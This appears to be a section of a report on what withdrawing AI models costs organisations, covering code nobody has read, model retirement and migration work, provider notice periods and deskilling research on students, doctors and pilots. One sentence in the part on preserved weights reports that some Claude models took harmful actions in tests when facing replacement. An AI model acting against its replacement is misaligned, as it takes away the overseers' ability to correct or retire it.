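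### Code that nobody on the team has read

People who write a piece of code usually know why it works as it does. Reviewers learn some of this if they read carefully, but almost none if they approve a change at a glance. When the code later breaks, someone has to figure out how it works before fixing it. An agent can do much of that reading. Without one, the team has to do it all with little or no prior understanding of the code, perhaps months after the tool disappeared and during an outage.

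A routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers with little explanation. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. This is a single case that the company chose, but it suggests that losing a tool could prolong outages more than it slows ordinary work.

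The amount of code to review has grown sharply. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every proposed change for defects before it can merge. It calculates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. If the AI were withdrawn, a company that relied on it this way would lose both the tool that writes most of its code and one of its checks on new code.

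Direct evidence on how well developers understand AI-written code is more limited. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and engineers told NPR about untangling AI-generated code passed on by colleagues. Neither account shows how common the problem is or how much time it adds to a repair. Chen and Stratton's results are mildly reassuring, because reviewers who comment more and ask for more revisions are evidently still reading the code.

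Clearer code would also be easier to take over if an AI tool were withdrawn. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than their colleagues' code in late 2025, but roughly equal by May 2026. If they are right, the hardest code to take over may be what the early agents wrote in 2025.

### How easily developers change tools

If the agent that wrote a program becomes unavailable, a competing one can open the same project, read code that no one on the team has read, and continue the work. A developer can install a competing agent in minutes, and Klotz lists more than half a dozen such products, including Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini Code Assist.

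Programmers have changed tools quickly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the traditional code editor faded within six months of Claude Code's arrival (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). By February 2026, a year after its first release, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all commits on GitHub, according to METR. The Decoder reports that some Google DeepMind staff may use it too, although Google makes a rival product.

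A team that relies on a coding agent to block faulty changes would need to install a replacement and then test it on the team's own code before trusting it with that job. Until then, programmers could use the new agent to draft code, but people would have to do more of the checking.

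## How products become tied to one model version, and what retiring it costs

A programmer can switch coding agents in minutes, but a company whose product runs on a model has more to redo. Its developers have adapted the product to one model version, and some of those adaptations stop working when the version changes. Moving from one OpenAI model to the next can break much the same things as moving from OpenAI to Google.

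A customer is locked in when switching costs keep them with a supplier or model they would otherwise leave. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move to another, which helps large providers keep their customers. But customers can't stay with a single version for long, because the provider will retire it. They then have to pay the switching cost on the provider's timetable.

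### Prompts and output formats

A prompt is the set of instructions that a product sends to the model with each request. In a mature product it can run to pages, and much of it corrects faults that developers noticed in one version of the model, such as rambling answers or invented order numbers. A newer version may have different faults, or may follow an old correction too literally. To repair a prompt, developers run a sample of real requests through both versions, compare the answers and reword the instructions. OpenAI advises customers to also compare cost and response times before switching.

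Newer versions can be worse at some tasks. In a Google forum thread, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer regretted losing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only model that had done one task in the developer's app reliably. Gemini 3 Flash got the same task wrong 90% of the time, by the developer's count. This is a single complaint about a preview version, but no one could have predicted such a failure from public benchmark scores.

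Often another program reads the model's answer. A claims system might ask for JSON, a text format with labelled fields, and copy the "amount" field into a payment. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early example of what can go wrong. On the same programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% for the March 2023 version to 10% for the June version. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a few lines of software can strip out. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones also fell, from 84% to 51%, which was harder to repair.

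A replacement model can cause failures that are harder to notice than code that won't run. It can drop a field or call tools in a different order while error rates stay flat, according to news.baeke.info (2026), which describes Microsoft's process for moving applications between models. Users may notice the problem before monitoring does. Developers can catch missing fields by checking every answer against a list of required ones, and they can build that check long before a model's retirement.

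### Tools and settings

Many products let the model call tools by sending a structured request for the product's software to do something, such as look up a booking. The software works only if it recognises the names and arguments in the request. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent and gave developers 18 days before it shut down the old one. Developers who read only the agent's final text had to change one line, but those who ran the agent's tools on their own computers had to handle new names for most of the tools, and file edits that replaced a range of lines instead of the whole file.

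Providers also remove settings, such as "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Developers often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's API returns an error if a request includes temperature or either of two related settings. Google deprecated the same three in July. Deleting the setting is quick, and an AI coding tool can do most such repairs. OpenAI offers instructions that its Codex agent can follow to migrate a project. But a developer who relied on the setting has to find another way to keep answers consistent, usually by rewriting the prompt.

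### Fine-tuned copies

A company might fine-tune a model on thousands of past customer emails paired with good replies. The provider normally keeps the resulting copy on its own computers. When OpenAI retires a base model, the fine-tuned copies of it stop working the same day.

The company then has to train a new copy on a newer model, which requires the original examples and a provider that offers training. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for self-serve customers. It has accepted no new organisations since May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stop working eight days later. After that, they can retrain with another supplier or try to get the same results from a stronger model with a longer prompt.

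Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, plans to keep fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 running until October 2027. A company that fine-tuned through Microsoft can therefore use its model about nine months longer than one that fine-tuned directly through OpenAI.

### Stored embeddings

Many products search a company's documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The product stores these lists, converts each new question the same way and looks for the closest matches. Each embedding model arranges its numbers differently, so lists from different models usually can't be meaningfully compared.

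When a provider retires the embedding model, the stored lists of numbers remain, but the product can't convert new questions, so the search stops working. If the developer only substitutes a new model, the database returns an error when the new lists differ in length from the old ones. When the lengths match, the search runs but returns irrelevant documents. To repair the search fully, the developer has to convert every document again from its original text, build a new index beside the old one and switch over when it is complete.

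A provider can spare its customers this work. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini Embedding 2 with the final version in November 2026, the two versions produced compatible numbers, so nobody had to rebuild an index, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Embedding models can also stay available for years. Google released text-embedding-004 in May 2024 and will keep it on its cloud platform until April 2027. But developers who used the same model through the separate Gemini API lost it in January 2026, after six weeks' notice.

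### Tests and approvals

Companies that test their products carefully also have to migrate their tests. A test that compares answers word for word fails when the new version phrases a correct answer differently. Many teams have a second model grade the answers instead, but a provider may retire the grader too, and then a changed score could come from either the product or the new grader. People then have to grade a sample themselves and set new pass marks. Providers can also withdraw the testing software. In June 2026, OpenAI gave customers until 30 November to stop using both its testing tool, Evals, and a feature that stored their prompts.

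In banking, medicine and other regulated fields, people outside the development team may have to approve a change of model version. Evidence that one version is accurate doesn't show that the next one is, so the company repeats the parts of its validation that depend on the model and waits for a reviewer. Military systems can need recertification for the same reason. Better coding tools do little to shorten the wait for review. Klotz says regulated firms prefer to buy certified software partly because demonstrating compliance is a burden. A firm that buys certified software leaves much of the retesting to the vendor.

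### How prompts perform on another model

Researchers have measured how well prompts carry over by tuning a prompt for one model and running it on others. In most of these experiments, a program tunes the prompt by rewriting it many times and keeping the wording that scores best.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts for solving chess puzzles. When prompts tuned for one model were used on another, performance improved in 31 of 49 pairings, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev helped all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but worsened performance on five others.

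Other tasks gave similarly mixed results. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks, then ran them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the originals, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the originals. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned two kinds of prompt on a Qwen model to separate conversations that overlap in one chat, then ran them on a Gemma model. One kind mostly kept its advantage over the untuned prompt, while the other mostly did worse than the untuned prompt.

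A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when some of its answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on 400 examples of judging whether a statement followed from a passage. When a model received a prompt tuned for a different model, its accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average, but about one answer in ten changed. If a company sorted insurance claims with such a mismatched prompt, about a tenth of its decisions could come out differently.

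Prompts tailored to a larger model do not necessarily transfer better to other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to what one model needed, then tested them on five others. At the least random setting, prompts shortened for a small Gemma model with 9 billion parameters averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other models. Prompts shortened for a Qwen model eight times as large did less well on the other models.

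The experiments suggest that a typical prompt loses little performance when moved to another model, but that nobody can predict which prompts will lose a lot. They mostly measure single answers to questions with a known solution, whereas an agent takes many steps in a row, so small losses add up. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes 82% of its tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes 67%.

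### A migration in numbers

Suppose a company has a product with 40 prompts, one fine-tuned model and 10 million embedded documents, and moves all of it to a new provider. The model price below is what Google charges for Gemini 4 Carbon, as Releasebot lists it. Everything else is an assumption:

- Staff cost $100 an hour, including overheads.
- Each prompt takes six hours of staff time and five rounds of 200 test requests. Each request has 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) going in, at $4 per million, and 500 coming out, at $20 per million.
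- The fine-tune uses 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Training goes through them three times and costs $25 per million tokens.
- The average document has 500 tokens, and embedding costs $0.10 per million. Hosting a second index during the changeover costs $300.

| Work | Machine cost | Staff hours | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing prompts | $800 | 240 | $24,000 |
| Output checks and tool code | negligible | 40 | $4,000 |
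| Retraining the fine-tuned model | $375 | 80 | $8,000 |
| Re-embedding the documents | $800 | 60 | $6,000 |
| Final tests and internal sign-off | negligible | 80 | $8,000 |
| Total | $1,975 | 500 | $50,000 |

Staff time makes up 96% of the total of about $52,000. Converting 10 million documents costs only $500 in computing and takes three and a half days at a million tokens a minute. The total depends far more on how long staff spend on each prompt. If an AI tool cut that from six hours to one, the total would fall to about $32,000.

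Three people working full-time would finish in a little over four weeks, well within the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises. One person would need more than twelve weeks and miss the deadline. If an outside reviewer then needed another eight weeks to approve the change, even the team of three would finish about 25 days after the old model stopped. In the withdrawal formula, M is $52,000 and d is 25 days.

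If the provider gave no notice, the whole migration would count towards d, although the team would presumably restore the most important prompts first. But an urgent withdrawal would rarely affect everything at once. Providers offer embedding models separately from chat models, so the document search would keep working if a fault forced a chat model offline.

### How providers retire versions

Developers face this work often. Anthropic retired 20 model versions between November 2024 and November 2026. Eleven have a date in their names, and they were retired a median of 14 months after that date.

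| Provider | Notice | Life of recent versions | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4.1: 21 months | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude 4 to 4.5: 12 to 15 months | Requests fail |
| Google | On its cloud platform, Google sets the date once a stable successor is out | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 months | On the Gemini API, requests often go to a successor |
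| Microsoft | Date set at launch, reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months, or 12 for some newer versions | Many deployments upgrade automatically |

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would retire GPT-5 on 11 December, exactly six months later. In October it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both seem to fall under the six-month promise. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten the notice period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives no reason for these two in its retirement list. Anthropic gave more than six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every version whose retirement it announced in 2026.

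Microsoft tells customers a model's retirement date from the start but names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. Its June 2026 schedule gives GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 just 12 months each, compared with 18 for GPT-5.1. Government customers can get longer. According to Microsoft, GPT-4.1 was due to retire in October 2026 on its commercial cloud but has until October 2027 on its government cloud.

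Google has moved fastest. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and will redirect all requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. In September, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated". On 2 November it announced that requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would go to newer models from 1 December, Releasebot reports.

Such automatic routing keeps most products running, but developers are more likely to miss the changes than if requests failed on a known date. Gemini 4 Carbon costs the same per token as Argon, but it can generate more tokens on complex tasks, which raises the bill and may make slow requests time out. The successors to the 2.5 models also reject some older request formats, so some requests may still fail.

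### Postponed dates and preserved weights

Providers sometimes postpone a model's retirement. In August 2025, Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed 5 February 2026 as the last day of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A customer recalled in the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* that Google later told customers the date was 31 March. Google closed the model on 1 June. The August list also gave 17 June 2026 as the end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google Cloud later changed to no earlier than 16 October.

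Google probably delayed the retirement a second time because it had no finished successor. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, another forum thread, a company that used both models in a live product asked what would replace them, since the next generation was still in preview. Complaints from users can also delay a retirement. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time to adjust, and didn't retire it there until February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft, by contrast, tells customers it grants no extensions.

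Providers routinely withdraw versions, but usually when a successor is ready. An urgent withdrawal could affect the newest model, which has no successor, so customers would have to return to an older version or switch to a rival. Older versions are often available. Anthropic, for example, listed 16 active versions in early December 2026. But a fault from a shared training method could rule out several of them at once.

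Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retired versions could in principle return as well. It retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic also lists safety among the downsides of retirement, because in tests some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

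The promise covers only storage, so it gives customers no right to use an old model. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept in the Claude app for paying users and on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. If a new version had to be withdrawn suddenly, a provider could restore an earlier one from stored weights, as long as it had enough spare computers.

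### Windsurf's week of notice

A retirement policy does not protect a customer when the provider ends only that customer's access. In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet for Windsurf, an AI code editor that offered models from several companies. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Other customers kept access to both models for months.

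Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough for everyone. Free and trial users lost direct access but could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and warned of possible short-term capacity problems. The OpenAI deal then fell through, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, agreed to buy Windsurf. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

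For paying users, d was close to zero because a substitute was already in the menu. The daily loss, g, was how much less useful Gemini was to those who preferred Claude. Windsurf's statement does not give the number of customers who left, and the company had good reason to sound calm. It was also unusually well prepared because it had built its editor to work with many models. A company with 40 prompts tuned to Claude and no other model tested would have had much more difficulty.

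### What gateways solve

A gateway gives other companies some of Windsurf's flexibility. It is a service or program that accepts a product's requests in one common format and translates them for each model provider. The developer can switch models by changing a name in the settings. Many gateways can also redirect requests automatically when a provider fails.

A gateway shrinks the code change needed to switch models, which was already small for most of the applications in Kim's study. Developers may still have to rewrite prompts, retrain a fine-tuned copy, convert stored documents or obtain a regulator's approval. The gateway can send requests to a new model within seconds, but that model may answer them badly.

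Translation can also hide differences between models. APIYI (2026), a gateway company, found that Google's own interface for Gemini 3.8 Flash returns an error if a developer asks for "minimal" thinking. The interface that imitates OpenAI's format ignores the setting, and the developer still pays for the thinking. A developer who moves to the new model through the second interface might not notice the problem until the bill arrives.

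Intermediaries also have their own timetables for retiring models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, normally gives 14 days' notice. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave Copilot users 25 days and warned that some administrators might have to switch on a replacement themselves. Make, which companies use to automate office tasks, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Microsoft sells a router that picks a model for each request, and its versions also have retirement dates.

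A gateway is most useful when the company has already tested a second model behind it. In the worked example, the company would have to do most of the 240 hours of prompt work in advance and repeat some of it whenever either provider retired a version. It would also need a second index of its documents to keep search working if it lost the embedding model. The extra index is cheap at the assumed prices, so the main expense of keeping a standby ready is staff time.

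## Skills and staff that are gone when the AI is switched off

A tested second model is a good fallback as long as the company can still use it. If a regulator bars AI from a task, or a fault affects every suitable model, the company has to fall back on older software, as some Pentagon staff did with Excel in 2026, or have people do the work. K in the withdrawal formula is the cost of rebuilding the skills and staff that these fallbacks require. This cost comes from three losses, which differ in how soon they appear and how long they take to repair.

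| Loss | When it starts | When the organisation notices | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get out of practice | Weeks or months after they hand over a task | When the AI stops or someone tests them without it | Probably weeks to months |
| Experienced staff leave | Months to years after the AI arrives | When the AI stops | Months if trained people are looking for work, otherwise years |
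| Nobody hires trainees | With the first cancelled intake | Five to ten years later, when senior staff run short | As long as the training takes |

These are rough estimates, because few studies follow the same workers for more than a few months.

### Learning a task with AI at hand

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes. All attended one large high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. KQED reports that the students had four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic and followed by a test without AI.

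The ordinary assistant raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. Students who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower in the tests than those who had never had AI. The hint version largely prevented this harm. The main weakness is that the experiment covers one school and short topics. The students were also still learning the material, so the result doesn't show whether people lose a skill they already have.

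Working programmers can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on finding errors in code, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

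Within the AI group, the seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who let the assistant write everything averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger learners may have asked better questions. The trial's main weakness is its small size. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group, and 35% of that group used it in their first pilot.

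Larger experiments have since found a smaller effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, and the researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of those problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without it. Those who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so the result partly reflects how hard they were willing to try.

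AI can also help people learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a trial by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding learning across the population, because the experiments are small and the large records of AI use don't include tests of unaided skill.

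If AI is withdrawn, staff who joined after it arrived may have to learn parts of the job for the first time, while colleagues who did the job before AI would only have to refresh what they knew.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of the direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

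Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), they compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

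The main weakness is that the researchers compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have changed. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and this would have hidden part of the decline. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that detection had fallen among most of the doctors. But Zhou points out that there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

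A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal because it removed the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a related but less well-validated measure.

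| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a drop to about 23%. They had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and a few of them did hardly any examinations in the last phase.

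*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years and also found no decline in unassisted examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. If that explains the difference, practice alone could restore the skill within months. But the doctors in all three studies kept practising throughout, because the software only marks the screen while they steer the camera and make the decisions. A worker who hands a whole task to AI gets much less practice.

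### Staff who leave

An organisation can lose the staff it would need to work without AI even if it lays no one off. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers and stops replacing those who leave once AI handles the routine claims. If 15% leave each year, 61 remain after three years. If the insurer then lost the AI and could hire and train five people a month, it would need about eight months to get back to 100 handlers.

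Nearly all firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had not changed their headcount. Call centres are likely to lose staff early, because chatbots can take over many of the conversations. A company could probably rehire agents who had left if it offered enough pay, but their knowledge of its products and systems would soon be out of date.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small pilot, so that customers could always reach a human.

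Klarna kept the assistant running while it hired, so it could set its own pace. If it had been forced to withdraw the assistant urgently, it would have needed to find hundreds of human agents at once, possibly in competition with other companies that had lost the same model. Its experience shows that a firm can bring people back into a job it had largely automated, but not how quickly it could do so in an emergency.

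### Trainees whom nobody hires

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed ADP payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

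Software development shows the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software engineering, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. At the same firms, employment of older developers grew by 6–12%.

Critics have asked whether rising interest rates explain the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does, and whether the decline began at the right time for AI to be the cause. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment in general but poorly explain a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their later data support them, because the gap kept widening up to mid-2026, long after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in 2024. But payroll records don't show why a firm decided against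 hiring someone, so AI's share of the decline remains uncertain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the book learning young workers bring from college more easily than the practical know-how that comes with experience (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Firms that hire fewer beginners for this reason will later have fewer people with that know-how.

The shortage takes years to appear. Suppose a company needs six years to turn a graduate into a senior engineer, hires no graduates from 2023 to 2026 and starts again in 2027. It would gain no new senior engineers from 2029 to 2032. If it lost its AI tools in 2030, it could offer higher pay to engineers at other companies, but that wouldn't work for a whole industry that had cut back at the same time. The real shortage would be much milder than in this example, because a gap of 19% is far from a complete stop in hiring.

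Beginners who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior developers, most of whom thought that learning with AI was shallower than learning from documentation and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design, which are harder to learn from a chatbot. The study relied on the developers' own views of their learning and did not test their skills.

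### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of what happens when people delegate more and more to AI. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate. Skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn at rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they forget at rate β as they delegate. Learning also depends on H, since people with some skill learn faster than complete beginners. ε, normally 0.01, represents what education can restore when no skill is left.

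Delegation has its own equation, where A is the AI's capability:

dD/dt = γ(A − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first part, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ. The second part is social pressure, with strength δ, because people also copy colleagues who delegate. Together the equations produce a feedback loop in which people delegate to a better AI, get worse from lack of practice, and delegate more as the gap widens. The name refers to an older paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

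The loop creates a threshold in AI capability, above which people's skill drops sharply. When Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80. Skill settled at 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and fell to 0.16 at a capability of 0.90. The steepest drop came at a capability between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the assumptions.

Recovery can be slower than loss because people with little skill relearn slowly at first. For example, if the learning and forgetting rates are both 0.1 a month, a person with a skill of 0.9 who delegates everything for a year falls to 0.27. They then need about 31 months of full practice to get back to 0.9, or about 55 months if they delegated for three years.

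The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which is poorly known. When Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, they got a learning rate about three times as high as the forgetting rate. At that ratio, the same person would recover from a year's delegation in about ten months. The paper warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover, but under its equations that could happen only if people relearned several times more slowly than they forgot.

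The evidence for the forgetting rates is also thin. Park and colleagues derived each rate from a single measured decline, including the Polish colonoscopy result. They counted the Turkish students' lower test scores as forgetting, although those students were still learning. They acknowledge that no one has observed the threshold and call it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

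On their benchmark-based measure of capability, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and later models scored 0.94 or more. If the threshold exists, doctors and programmers passed it years ago. The Norwegian and Japanese results show no sign of a collapse, though a slow one might not be visible yet.

### When an old skill is not worth keeping

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Few accountants could still balance a large company's books by hand, and nobody trains them to. On this view, people who keep up an obsolete skill could spend that time on something more useful. A company worried about losing its AI could buy a second model instead of paying staff to practise.

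Park and colleagues tested this argument by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only one of the two tasks, people who put all the time they saved into the other task ended up with slightly more skill overall. When AI became good at both, both skills collapsed. They conclude that moving to other work only delays the loss. But the model measures skill, not output, so it can't show that anyone would be worse off while the AI kept working.

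The argument for dropping old skills is strongest when the tool is reliable and its user controls it. A calculator still works after its maker goes bankrupt, but a model on a provider's computers can stop working if the provider decides to withdraw it or a government orders it shut down. The model's past accuracy is little help in predicting whether that will happen.

Some skills are also useful while the AI is running. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember exact commands and more need to read code, find errors and understand the design, because checking the AI's work requires those abilities. An organisation that loses these skills becomes worse at noticing that a model is faulty, and so at deciding whether to withdraw it.

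Staff use AI for some work they never had the skill to do themselves. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets software developers do, found that 36.9% of what they reported was work that had been beyond their reach or impractical without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped non-technical consultants with data science, but the consultants lost the ability once the AI was gone. If such work became essential, an organisation that withdrew the AI would have to hire specialists it had never employed.

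### What keeping a skill alive requires

Airline pilots let the autopilot fly for most of a flight but have to take over if it fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airlines have pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. Its rules require pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Pilots also train and take tests in simulators.

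According to Park and colleagues, airline pilots who flew by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight had still lost some of their mental skills, and 38–44% failed basic tests of situational awareness in simulators. One line of research found that manual control held up better, although a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann found that automation erodes that too. Pilots therefore have to practise working out where the aircraft is and what to do next, as well as flying by hand. The office equivalent would be to decide a difficult claim from the raw documents, which takes more skill than approving an AI's summary.

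Someone also has to test whether staff can still work without AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites research by Joyner and colleagues suggesting that people may not notice their own skills fading, so asking them is a poor check. Hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail, and an office could similarly switch off its AI for a day and measure the backlog.

Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI. With a very capable AI, the rule raised lasting skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but people still lost more than two thirds of what they could have had. To keep just over half, people had to work without AI two days in every five. These figures depend on the same untested assumptions as the threshold, so an employer can't use them to decide how much practice is enough.

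The output lost to practice is easier to work out. Suppose a team spends one day in five without AI. If AI raises its daily output by a tenth, the team loses about 2% of its weekly output. If AI doubles its output, the loss is 10%, and if AI quadruples it, 15%. Practice therefore reduces output most for the teams that would lose the most in a withdrawal. Some staff may also resist it. METR found that developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Without a rule like the one for pilots, a manager facing a deadline can easily cancel practice.

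## Users attached to an AI persona: Replika and GPT-4o

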